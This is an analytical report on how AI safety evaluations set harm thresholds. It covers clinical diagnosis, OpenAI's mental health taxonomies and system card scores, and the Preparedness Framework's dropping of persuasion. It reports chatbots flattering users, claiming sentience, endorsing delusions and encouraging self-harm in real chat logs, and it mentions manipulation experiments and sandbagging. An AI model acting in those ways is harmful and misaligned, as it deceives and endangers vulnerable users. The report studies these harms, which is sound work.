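# What counts as harm in AI safety evaluation: clinical, numerical and legal thresholds, and what falls below them

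## What a harm threshold is and why evaluators need one

A safety evaluation tests how likely an AI model is to harm people, either through its own behaviour or through someone's misuse of it. In the simplest form, a developer or outside tester writes prompts, collects the model's replies and scores each reply against a written rule about what the model should not produce. Testers also use red-teaming, which means searching for inputs that make a model misbehave, and some run experiments that measure how volunteers change as they talk with the model. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model, what to train out of it and which safeguards to add.

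All of this presupposes some idea of what harm is. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research that governments set in motion at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, defines safety as being unlikely to cause harm, risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity, and a hazard as anything with the potential to cause harm, "such as loss of life or injury". Its glossary has no entry for harm itself. The gap hardly matters for much of what the report covers, since nobody needs a definition to see that a model should not help someone make a nerve agent, but it matters a good deal when people disagree about whether an effect is harmful.

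System safety, an engineering discipline that spread through the nuclear and aviation industries between the 1950s and the 1980s, has a vocabulary that shows which parts of an evaluation depend on a definition of harm. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI. An attribute is an observable property of a system, and a measure puts a number on it. A criterion is the standard for judging whether that number is within safe bounds. A breach signals a hazard, which may or may not go on to hurt someone. One of the paper's examples is the HONEST score, the share of a model's sentence completions that contain offensive language. Evaluators can compute this score without a theory of harm, but they need one to decide what share is too high and to choose to count offensive sentences rather than, say, sentences that discourage a reader from getting a second opinion.

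Researchers often don't state a criterion for their measures. Rismani and colleagues collected 791 measures from 257 academic papers, in a search that closed in February 2024, and found an explicit criterion for only 213 of them, about 27%. They found no paper that traced a measurement of a single component, such as a model or its training data, to a harm that a user later experienced.

### Three kinds of threshold

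A harm threshold is the condition an effect must meet before an institution treats it as harm. It can be clinical, numerical or legal.

An effect meets a clinical threshold when a person's symptoms amount to a diagnosable disorder or a psychiatric emergency. OpenAI uses this kind of threshold in its mental health taxonomies, which are guides that define types of sensitive conversation and how its models should respond. A numerical threshold is either a quantity, such as a number of deaths or a sum of money lost, or a requirement that the risk be measurable. An effect meets a legal threshold when the law recognizes it as an injury or a prohibited result, such as the "significant harm" in the European Union's ban on manipulative AI.

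Evaluators have good reasons to want a harm threshold. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns et al., 2025) explains why safety engineers focused for decades only on physical damage to people, property and the environment. Such damage is politically neutral because almost everyone agrees it is bad, inspectors can see and count it, and older machines could do little other harm. A diagnosis or a court ruling has some of the same appeal, because someone other than the evaluator has already set the standard, and two evaluators who apply it will probably agree. Without a threshold, the meaning of "safety" expands. The paper cites a journalist, Reed Albergotti, who compares some current proposals to making the US workplace safety agency responsible for job discrimination too.

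### Looking and acting

A harm threshold can determine what an evaluator looks for or when somebody acts, and much confusion comes from treating the two as the same. For example, a doctor measures nearly every patient's blood pressure but prescribes drugs for it to relatively few.

Fearnley and colleagues separate the definition of harm from the judgment that a system is unsafe. They propose counting any emotional or mental suffering as psychological harm, including passing frustration or sadness. They reject requiring a diagnosis because it would disconnect the definition from what users experience. They add that a system that frustrates people is not necessarily unsafe. It is unsafe only when the risk it poses is unacceptable, which is a separate judgment with its own threshold. The risk threshold that Bengio and colleagues describe belongs to this second judgment. It is a limit, expressed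 in numbers or words, that triggers specific measures when a risk exceeds it.

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) similarly chose to count outcomes too small to be "significant harm" under EU law. One reason was research ethics, since researchers may not inflict serious harm on volunteers in order to measure it. They also wanted to detect a wider variety of harms, and they thought that small harms to individuals might add up to a large harm to society.

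If an institution monitors only the cases serious enough to act on, it will have no records of anything below its threshold for action, and so no way to find out whether that threshold is in the right place. This seems to me the strongest argument for monitoring less serious cases too, even when the institution doesn't intend to act on them.

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) warns that detecting a pattern across many conversations may require keeping a sensitive history of them, which may create a new risk. Deciding when to act involves a harder trade-off, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed.

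### Diffuse harm, process harm and outcome harm

Diffuse harm is small for each person or event but spread over many people or a long time. Car exhaust is the standard example. No single car emits enough to hurt anyone, but the fumes from many cars can build up to an unhealthy level. In *Rights against Polluters*, Kernohan discusses this kind of harm using the philosopher Joel Feinberg's term, "accumulative harm".

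With chatbots, harm can build up over one person's conversations. Li and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a user who keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the distress, offers a plausible reading and breaks no rule, but over many sessions the assistant keeps endorsing the same story. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, finds the same gap in current practice. Testers score one turn at a time, so they can miss a conversation that creates emotional dependency over weeks without a single offending turn.

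Harm can also be divided into process harm and outcome harm. Process harm is the wrong done by how a person is influenced, for example by bypassing their reasoning, regardless of the result. Outcome harm is the damage that follows from the influence, such as a worse decision or poorer health. A chatbot that invents a deadline to rush someone into buying insurance does process harm even if the policy suits the buyer. According to Akbulut and colleagues, manipulation always involves process harm, but involves outcome harm only if it works and the result is bad for the person.

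The researchers measured process harm and outcome harm separately in experiments with 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Participants rated a belief about public policy, finance or health on a scale from 0 to 100, then talked for at least five exchanges with a model that had a hidden goal. In one version the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics; in another they gave it only the goal. A control group read information cards instead. Afterwards everyone rated the belief again and faced choices with real stakes, including one about money. The researchers used the frequency of manipulative tactics in the model's messages as a proxy for process harm, and the change in beliefs and behaviour, compared with the control group, as a proxy for outcome harm. The second proxy also counts participants whom the model won over with a fair argument, so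 the researchers called it "persuasive" rather than "manipulative" efficacy.

### Two ways to be wrong

Wherever evaluators set a harm threshold, they will miss some harmful cases and flag some harmless ones. A test's sensitivity is the share of harmful cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless cases it does not flag.

An invented example shows the trade-off between sensitivity and specificity. Suppose 50 of 1,000 conversations did real harm. One tester flags only psychiatric emergencies, catching 9 of the 50 and wrongly flagging 1 of the other 950, for a sensitivity of 18% and a specificity of 99.9%. A second tester flags any sign of reliance on the chatbot, catching 45 of the 50 and wrongly flagging 190 of the rest, for a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. Of the second tester's 235 flagged conversations, only 45 were harmful, fewer than one in five. When harm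 is rare, even a fairly specific test yields mostly false alarms. A researcher who only wants to know where to look next can accept this, but a company that interrupts the user or ends the conversation at every flag probably can't.

Calculating either figure also requires knowing which conversations were harmful, and for borderline cases there may be no agreed answer. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of test prompts built around cases on which people disagree, and finds that raters' traits, such as their education and their experience of toxic content, explained part of the disagreement. Raters also gave higher harm ratings to prompts that involved imminent risks and tangible harms. An evaluator who takes such ratings as the truth will therefore tend to undercount diffuse harm.

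### A six-month case

Ruth is an invented user. In spring, she and two friends talk over most of her decisions, such as whether to change jobs, how to handle her brother and which flat to rent. She starts putting the same questions to a chatbot, which answers at once. By autumn she has stopped asking her friends and does what the chatbot recommends without weighing its answers. She sleeps well, has kept her job and has lost no money.

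A clinician who examined Ruth would find no disorder and no emergency. An evaluator using a numerical threshold would record no deaths, injuries or financial loss. The number of messages she sends has risen, but that only measures use. A lawyer would find no injury to claim for and no result that a statute prohibits. Nobody designed these tests to detect a change in who makes a person's decisions, so the lack of findings is poor evidence that Ruth is fine.

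Ruth's story does not show that the three tests missed a harm, because so far it contains a change but no bad outcome. Her friends may have given terrible advice, or she may have turned to the chatbot because they had stopped answering her calls. In their work on accumulative risks, Li and colleagues point out that advice is supposed to change what people believe and do, and that studies of AI companions have found short-term drops in loneliness. Anyone who alleges harm has to name the bad outcome and then examine its connection with the use of the system.

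### Harm as a setback to interests

A bad outcome need not be defined by a symptom, a sum or a legal claim. The best-known alternative in legal philosophy is from Feinberg's *Harm to Others* (1984), which defines harm objectively, as a setback to a person's interests. According to *Taming the Beast*, Henberg's review of the book, Feinberg thought physical hurt too narrow a test. He also rejected psychological hurt, because unusually sensitive people can suffer from permissible acts, and because a person can be harmed without suffering, as when someone ruins her reputation without her knowledge.

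An interest, in this sense, is a stake in how something turns out. In *Harm and Self-Interest*, Feinberg distinguishes welfare interests from ulterior interests. Welfare interests are in things people need whatever their aims, such as health and enough money. Ulterior interests are in long-range goals, such as raising a family or writing a book. Wanting something is not enough to give a person an interest in it. A football fan who has placed no bet, for example, may long for a win and still have no stake in it.

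On this account, whether Ruth has been harmed depends on what her interests are. If keeping those two friends is one of her lasting aims, drifting apart from them sets back an ulterior interest, even though she feels well and may not have noticed. Her ability to decide for herself is plausibly a welfare interest, since she will need it for almost any goal she might have, and especially when the chatbot is wrong. But suppose her judgment gets duller, nothing else in her life suffers and she does not care. Some philosophers would say the chatbot has still harmed her, because they hold that sharp judgment is part of a person's good whether or not she wants it. Feinberg disagrees, holding that a person loses by becoming worse in such ways only if she had a stake in being better or if the change damages her other interests.

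Judging whether someone has been harmed also requires a baseline for comparison. Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, examines two: the person's condition before the event, and the condition they would otherwise have been in. The two baselines can lead to different conclusions. In an example of Feinberg's, a kidnapper keeps a model from a pageant in which she would have won a million dollars, which leaves her no poorer than before but poorer than she would have been. In Perry's opposite example, two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. The owner is worse off than before, but no worse off than he would have been without the first fire. Feinberg favours the comparison with what would have happened, and Perry favours the comparison with the past. The dispute is still open, and *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*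 (2012) lists five serious objections to the view it defends.

The choice affects how one would study Ruth. If her friends were about to move abroad anyway, she is worse off than in spring, but perhaps not because of the chatbot. If she had been growing more confident in her own decisions and the chatbot stopped that growth, surveys in spring and autumn might show no change. Repeated surveys measure the difference from the past, while an experiment with a control group estimates the difference from what would otherwise have happened. With either design, a researcher who follows Feinberg would also have to ask Ruth what she wants from her friends and from her own judgment, which none of the three thresholds requires.

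## Clinical diagnosis as the test of harm

Psychiatrists mostly diagnose from one of two manuals, the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) or the World Health Organization's *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD). The DSM lists symptoms for each disorder, usually with a minimum number and duration. For major depression, a person must have at least five of nine symptoms for two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest. For many disorders, the symptoms must also cause "clinically significant distress or impairment" at work, with other people or in some other important part of life. The DSM gives no numerical threshold for "clinically significant", so the clinician has to judge.

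The American Psychiatric Association listed homosexuality as a disorder until 1973. Robert Spitzer, the psychiatrist who drafted the case for removing it, argued that a condition should count as a disorder only if it regularly causes distress or generally impairs a person's ability to function, and pointed out that many gay people had neither problem. In 1994 the DSM's fourth edition added a requirement of distress or impairment to the criteria for many more disorders, to stop clinicians from diagnosing people who had symptoms but were coping well.

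The diagnostic threshold exists largely to protect people from labels and treatment they don't need. Insurers also use diagnoses to decide what to pay for, and researchers use them to decide whom to recruit for a trial. The threshold can serve these purposes without detecting every way a person's mental life can get worse.

### People just below the line

Someone with four symptoms of depression differs little from someone with five. *Depression, Disability Days, and Days Lost From Work* (Broadhead, Blazer and colleagues, 1990) followed 2,980 people in North Carolina for a year. People with major depression had nearly five times the risk of disability of people with no symptoms. People with minor depression, meaning low mood but too few symptoms for a diagnosis of major depression, had only about one and a half times the risk. But minor depression was so much more common that it accounted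 for 51% more disability days in the community than major depression did.

Psychosis, in which a person loses touch with reality through delusions or hallucinations, tends to develop gradually. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) uses a staging model that other researchers built from patients at a New York clinic. Psychosis later developed in 6% of patients who had only "negative" symptoms, such as social withdrawal, 11% of those with moderate "attenuated" symptoms (weaker versions of delusions and hallucinations), and 28% of those with severe attenuated symptoms.

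Those risks are high, but most patients at each of these stages did not become psychotic, so psychiatrists have argued for years about what to do with them. The DSM's fifth edition, published in 2013, listed attenuated psychosis as a condition that needs more research, not as a full diagnosis. Critics had warned that a full diagnosis would lead doctors to medicate many young people who were never going to become psychotic.

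### The status of "AI psychosis" and AI addiction

Neither "AI psychosis" nor AI addiction is a recognized diagnosis. "AI psychosis" refers to cases in which long conversations with a chatbot seem to trigger, intensify or supply the content of psychotic experiences. The Montreal researchers Hudon and Stip call the term descriptive rather than diagnostic, as cited in Lee's Korean-language review of the evidence, *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가* (2026). A team in London has adopted "AI-associated psychosis" as a provisional label, according to Pixel Magazine's *Psiquiatras discutem se a “psicose de IA” é um diagnóstico real* (2026), and psychiatrists are still debating whether they need a new category. For now, clinicians have to give such patients an existing diagnosis, such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder.

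Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) prefer the term "AI delusions" in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. The DSM defines a delusion as a belief that stays fixed despite conflicting evidence. It is a single symptom, and a person can have one without the hallucinations, disorganized speech and loss of functioning that often come with psychosis.

The DSM recognizes only one behavioural addiction, gambling. It lists internet gaming disorder as a subject for further research, while the ICD recognizes gaming disorder as a diagnosis. Neither manual has an entry for chatbots. A therapist can help someone whose chatbot use is wrecking their life, but evaluators have no agreed criteria for counting such people.

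According to Lee, researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee searched 578,058 clinical records from one hospital for words related to AI, narrowed the results to patients with a psychotic diagnosis, and read what remained. That left 73 patients. In 28 of them, chatbot use appeared to have made the psychosis worse. Another 28 had delusions about AI but showed no sign of having used it, and 17 used chatbots in ordinary ways.

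*AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that among 215,712 people who received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026, 28 (0.013%) had psychosis that worsened with chatbot use. The chatbot amplified existing symptoms in 18 of them and appeared to bring on new symptoms in only three. Seventeen of the 28 were in their first episode of psychosis. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, thinks these patients are especially vulnerable because they are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them.

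The study covers a single hospital, and nobody has clinically validated its rating system. Lee adds that a record mentions chatbots only if somebody brought them up, so 0.013% may be too low. Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a notably sycophantic model, in May 2024. The timing is weak evidence against GPT-4o in particular, because far more people were using chatbots by then. Since the researchers kept only patients with a psychotic diagnosis, they could not have found anyone whom a chatbot had pushed toward psychosis but not as far as a diagnosis.

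### OpenAI's taxonomies

AI developers see a different population from clinicians, including users who never talk to a doctor. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the company's process for finding and helping users in distress. The company first maps the types of potential harm into taxonomies, which guide both training and measurement. It then measures these harms using evaluations, real conversations and user research, and asks outside mental health experts to review its definitions and policies. Finally, it retrains the model, changes the product and keeps measuring to see whether the changes worked.

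OpenAI worked on three areas: psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms; suicide and self-harm; and emotional reliance on AI. Within mental health, it began with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common among emergencies and very intense when they happen. Depression affects more people, but OpenAI reasoned that its existing work on suicide dealt with depression in its most acute form. The clinicians it consulted endorsed these priorities.

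OpenAI's mental health taxonomy covers more than diagnosable disorders. It includes less severe signals, such as an isolated delusion, and emotional reliance, which no manual lists as a disorder. But OpenAI defined emotional reliance by its pronounced form. The taxonomy separates healthy engagement from concerning use, and its example of concerning use is an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of the user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. That is very close to the DSM's requirement of distress or impairment. Ruth, the invented user who has handed her decisions to a chatbot, would probably not meet this definition. She sees less of her friends, but she has no special attachment to the chatbot and would happily switch to another.

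The table gives OpenAI's estimates of how often each kind of conversation occurs, and its results for the model it deployed on October 3, 2025.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who show possible signs in a given week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages that show possible signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Compliant replies in automated tests, August model | 27% | 77% | 50% |
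| Compliant replies in automated tests, October model | 92% | 91% | 97% |
| Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Estimated fall in non-compliant replies in real use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |

The weekly figure for suicide covers users whose conversations contain explicit indicators of planning or intent. The test results in the psychosis column cover the whole mental health taxonomy, including isolated delusions.

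ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, as Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reported, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is about 1.2 million. ChatGPT did not harm everyone in these totals, which include people who were already psychotic when they opened the app and people whom the chatbot persuaded to see a doctor.

The automated scores also need careful interpretation. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that the company built these tests around cases its existing models handled badly. An old model will score poorly on a test made from its own failures, so some of the increase from 27% to 92% may come from the choice of cases. Clinicians found a smaller improvement, but they compared the new model with GPT-4o and used different conversations, so the two results do not contradict each other. In the clinicians' comparison,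 undesired replies fell by 39%, which means the new model still gave 61% as many as GPT-4o.

The clinicians also disagreed among themselves. More than 170 contributed to the work, and psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies from conversations about psychosis, suicide and emotional reliance, the cases OpenAI had picked out as most serious. They agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. Two raters who each approved half the replies at random would agree 50% of the time, so on that assumption the clinicians were roughly halfway between chance and full agreement. A score of 97% measures how well a model follows OpenAI's written guide, and a good clinician might still object to some of the replies that passed.

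### Rare conditions and false alarms

When a detector screens hundreds of millions of people for something as rare as psychosis, most of its flags can be wrong even if it is accurate. If 0.07% of a million users show signs of psychosis or mania, a detector with 90% sensitivity finds 630 of those 700 people and misses 70. If it also has 99.9% specificity, it wrongly flags about 999 of the other 999,300 users. Only 39% of its 1,629 flags are then correct.

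That result assumes an excellent detector. A detector with 99% specificity would raise about 9,993 false flags, and only 6% of its flags would be right. For 90% of flags to be right at the same sensitivity, specificity would have to be about 99.993%.

Counting the first detector's flags alone would also inflate estimates of prevalence, putting the share of users who show signs of psychosis or mania at 0.16%, more than double the true figure. OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures such rare conversations can greatly affect the numbers, and that its estimates may change materially.

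Moore and colleagues found false alarms even in the chat logs of people in serious trouble, where real cases should be far more common. They had a language model search the logs for users' suicidal and violent thoughts, then checked every hit by hand. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages the model had marked as suicidal, but only 82 of the 133 it had marked as violent.

Lowering the threshold to include milder states raises the share of flags that are right, because those states are more common. But their signs are also much harder to tell from ordinary life, which lowers specificity and tends to reduce that share. A user who writes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts is easier to pick out than one who chats every evening.

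### What later system cards report

Developers report how they tested a model in a system card. OpenAI's cards have continued to cover mental health and emotional reliance, but the scores are not directly comparable across cards. In November 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.883 on mental health and 0.945 on emotional reliance, down from 0.944 and 0.986 for the October model. In the same table, the August model scored 0.688 on emotional reliance, but OpenAI had reported a score of 0.507 for that model a month earlier.

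OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes tests in which an AI plays a difficult user who reacts to what the model writes, and graders check every reply. In OpenAI's older tests, the user's side of the conversation was fixed and graders checked only the model's last reply. In the newer tests, GPT-5.5 Instant complied with policy in 99.9% of its replies on mental health, 96.3% on emotional reliance and 91.3% on self-harm.

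OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update, reports a statistically significant drop in the self-harm score, from 96.7% for the previous production model to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the model with real users, and planned to investigate the discrepancy. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.1% on emotional reliance. These scores are the share of replies without a violation, so at 96.1%, a conversation with 20 replies would have about a 55% chance of containing at least one violation if violations occurred at random. The tests are deliberately harder than normal use, so the real rate should be much lower.

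Two changes make these tests less focused on obvious emergencies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the user's intent, so the model has to infer it from the whole conversation. OpenAI also applies a stricter threshold for emotional reliance to users under 18 than to adults, so it evidently accepts that the right threshold depends on who the user is.

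All these scores describe the model's replies. The commentator thezvi notes in *GPT 5.5* that they measure only whether the model violated policy. Finding out whether anyone felt better or worse a month later would require linking conversations to health outcomes.

### Before the crisis

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues studied how models behave while a user is getting worse. They collected 18 reported cases in which a chatbot seemed to have contributed to severe harm, three each for addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. Using GPT-5, they turned these into 2,160 scenarios with users of different ages, sexes and incomes, and wrote each user's messages in three to five stages based on clinical accounts of how the condition develops. In one addiction scenario, a young girl starts by asking the chatbot whether it likes puppies. At stage 1 she calls it her secret best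 friend. By stage 4 she is crying and shaking because it has stopped answering, and she threatens to smash her iPad.

Four models replied to these messages: GPT-5, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Google's Gemma 3 and Euryale, a model popular for companionship and role-play. A smaller OpenAI model then judged whether each reply made further harm more likely, less likely or neither. It rated 37% as making further harm more likely.

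Stages 1 and 2 accounted for 54.8% of these harmful replies, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues conclude that models fail to recognize early warning signs. But these stages make up half of all the stages in the study (12 of 24, counting each condition once), so about half of the harmful replies would have come early even if models had done equally badly throughout.

The harm rate at each stage is better evidence, and it fell for the three general-purpose models as the user's condition became more obvious. Between stage 1 and stage 4, the share of harmful replies fell from 20.8% to 6.9% for GPT-5, from 50.9% to 31.7% for Gemma, and from 41.2% to 25.5% for Llama. Euryale did badly at every stage. The models also did much better on depression than on addiction or homicide. The researchers suggest this is because users in the depression scenarios named their symptoms, while users in the homicide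 scenarios only described what they were doing.

Two features of the design weaken the result. When the judging model assessed a friendly reply at stage 1, its input included a description of how the girl's story was expected to end. In real life, most children who call a chatbot their best friend will not end up in withdrawal, and a warm answer may be fine. The researchers also wrote the users' messages in advance, so the girl gets worse whatever the model replies, and the study cannot show that a better early reply would have helped.

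Moore and colleagues instead studied real conversations, using the chat logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots. They obtained many of the logs through a support group. The logs contain 391,562 messages, mostly exchanged with GPT-4o. The researchers, who included a psychiatrist, drew up 28 codes for what users and chatbots did, such as declaring romantic interest or endorsing a delusion. A language model applied the codes, and on a sample of 560 messages it matched the majority view of three human raters 78% of the time.

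More than 70% of the chatbots' messages in the logs contained sycophancy, and in 37.5% the chatbot told users that they or their ideas had great significance. In one log, it told a user that an idea he had just described was the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". Chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of theirs. About half of the logs involved home-made scientific theories, such as ones about faster-than-light travel.

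In these logs, users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages and violent thoughts in 82, together about one message in 2,600, so an evaluator who searched only for emergencies would have read very little of the logs. OpenAI's taxonomy would cover more messages because it includes isolated delusions. It would still be hard to say at which message any of these users crossed a threshold, because the chatbot's praise and the user's claims tended to escalate together.

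When a user or a chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as it was after other messages. The logs are not enough to determine whether romantic talk keeps people chatting or whether people who are already deeply involved are more likely to talk that way. The researchers also excluded anyone whose logs showed no delusions, and they had no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm, many of whom may have received just as much flattery.

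### The case for the clinical line

The best reason to prioritize diagnosable disorders and emergencies is that models still mishandle them. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, when users expressed suicidal thoughts, chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in only 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. A company with few clinicians can reasonably argue that it should fix this before addressing excessive use. The simulation complicates the argument a little, because GPT-5 already did well at the late stages and had the most room to improve at the early ones. But the evidence that early replies matter is much weaker than the evidence that people have died.

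A diagnosis is an outside standard, so OpenAI can't loosen the DSM's criteria for mania when a new model scores badly. A developer that borrows clinical language for its own taxonomies gets only part of this benefit, because it can rewrite them, and OpenAI does refine its own. Clinicians agree on 71% to 77% of replies in serious cases, and they seem unlikely to agree more often about mild ones.

A clinical test can also treat ordinary attachment as illness. Psychiatry has made this mistake before, classifying a harmless way of living as a disorder, and it took a long campaign to reverse it. OpenAI's post includes a sample conversation in which a user says they like talking to AIs more than to real people. The retrained model thanks the user, explains that it is there to add to what people offer, not replace it, and asks what makes talking to it easier. Many users would take this well, but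 someone who is housebound, recently widowed or half joking might find it patronizing. With a looser definition of emotional reliance, many more people would get this response. Some of them may benefit from talking to a chatbot, since trials have found that chatbot use can reduce loneliness, though it also has drawbacks.

This argument is strong against diagnosing or interrupting people below the diagnostic threshold, but much weaker against monitoring them. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymized data on borderline cases with outside researchers, including worrying patterns of use that led to no reported harm, because these could reveal early warning signs. Sheffield, of the Vanderbilt study, told Psychiatric News that psychiatrists should start asking patients how and how much they use AI, partly because using it may lead them to talk to other people less.

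## Severity and measurability as the test of harm

Many AI developers have separate rules for catastrophes, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers that have published such rules. "Frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable models. In a typical policy, the developer names the capabilities it will watch, the level at which each becomes dangerous, and the safeguards a model needs once it reaches that level. Reaching one of these numerical thresholds can delay a model's release.

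### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is its policy for severe risks. OpenAI is rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, still applies the April 2025 version to a new model.

OpenAI makes a capability a "Tracked Category", which it measures for each major release, only if the risk meets five criteria:

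1. **Plausible.** OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. **Measurable.** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe.** A plausible scenario ends in the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or in hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
4. **Net new.** Nobody could bring about the outcome with the tools of 2021, at least not on the same scale, at the same cost or with the same kind of perpetrator.
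5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** Once the outcome occurs, people feel the severe harm immediately, or it is inevitable because nobody has a feasible remedy.

Three capabilities qualify: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical level. OpenAI will not release a model that reaches High until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical needs such safeguards even during development.

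A risk that fails any of the five criteria is excluded. Suppose a chatbot made 800 million people slightly worse at managing money, costing each of them $250. The $200 billion total would count as severe, since OpenAI's definition does not require the damage to come from one event, and economists might be able to measure it. But the losses would build up gradually, and OpenAI could presumably stop them by changing the model, so the risk would fail the fifth criterion.

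A slow harm can meet the fifth criterion if nobody can stop it. The criterion excludes harms that are both slow and reversible, including much of what this report calls diffuse harm. However, people can only reverse a harm they have noticed, and a company is less likely to notice a harm it does not track.

The second criterion is similarly circular. Whether a risk is measurable depends partly on how much researchers have worked on measuring it, and developers have less reason to fund that work when they do not track the risk. OpenAI partly addresses this with its "Research Categories", capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet all five criteria. It commits to working out how harm from these capabilities might happen and to developing better tests for them. The current categories are long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in tests), autonomous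 replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological capabilities.

### The removal of persuasion

In the first version of the framework, OpenAI (2023) tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. A model would reach the Critical level for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their interests. OpenAI said it would not release a model that still scored High in any category after safeguards, and would stop developing one that still scored Critical.

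In one of OpenAI's tests, raters compared arguments written by a model with arguments that people had posted on a Reddit debating forum. By early 2025 the company's models were doing better than most of the human writers, but not better than the very best.

In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked categories without making it a research category. It said that its framework covers only harms that meet its definition of "severe", and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and cited its support for technical standards and state laws that help people trace the origin of AI-generated content.

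OpenAI's announcement *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists what would take the framework's place: the Model Spec (OpenAI's guide to how its models should behave), restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI also said it would keep studying its models' persuasive and relational capabilities, including their effects on emotional wellbeing.

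OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how the company banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that were promoting a supposed Israeli think tank, whose "sovereignty" index favored Russia. The campaign seems to have reached few people. This sort of investigation can catch operators who conceal what they are doing, but it is much less likely to catch a model that talks users into bad decisions without anyone intending it to, because there is no suspicious account to ban.

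The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found OpenAI's argument "entirely unpersuasive". Thezvi accepts that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but sees no way it could deal with a model that can talk almost anyone into almost anything. Thezvi also argues that the whole purpose of such a framework is to track risks long before they become problems. When thezvi asked OpenAI's o3 model to assess the change, its response included a recommendation to bring persuasion back as at least a research category. A model's output is not much evidence, but the suggestion is a good one, and OpenAI's stated reasons do not really address it.

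### Persuasion under the five criteria

OpenAI has not published an assessment of persuasion against each criterion. It specifically cites only severity, so what follows about the other four is inference.

Persuasion probably meets the plausibility criterion. A model that could convince almost anyone of anything could convince a laboratory worker to release a pathogen. OpenAI tracked persuasion for 16 months, which suggests it once thought persuasion could lead to catastrophe.

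Measurability is more doubtful. Researchers can measure how far a conversation shifts someone's beliefs, as Google DeepMind did in its manipulation experiments. But OpenAI wants tests that closely track the potential for severe harm, and a modest shift in someone's views on public policy is a poor predictor of whether thousands of people will die. OpenAI came closest to addressing this point in May 2026, in a different document published 13 months after it removed persuasion. It wrote that many manipulation risks are best handled by monitoring after release rather than by testing models beforehand.

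OpenAI's stated ground is severity, so the outcome depends mostly on how it defines severe harm. A rigged election or a public that no longer believes anything it reads would be very bad, but either would count as severe only if it led to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or to enormous economic losses. Under this definition, persuasion can lead to severe harm but is never itself a severe harm. The same is true of hacking, but the path from a disabled power grid to deaths is shorter and easier to model.

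Whether persuasion is net new depends on how one describes the outcome. Governments and advertisers were persuading millions of people long before 2021. But under OpenAI's wording, an old outcome can still count if AI lets a new kind of perpetrator achieve it or makes it much cheaper. One person running a million tailored conversations at once would seem to qualify.

The fifth criterion is similarly ambiguous, because the outcome could be either a changed belief or what people do because of it. Persuasion usually fails if the outcome is the belief, since people can change their minds back. It may pass if the outcome includes their actions, some of which, such as a massacre, can't be undone.

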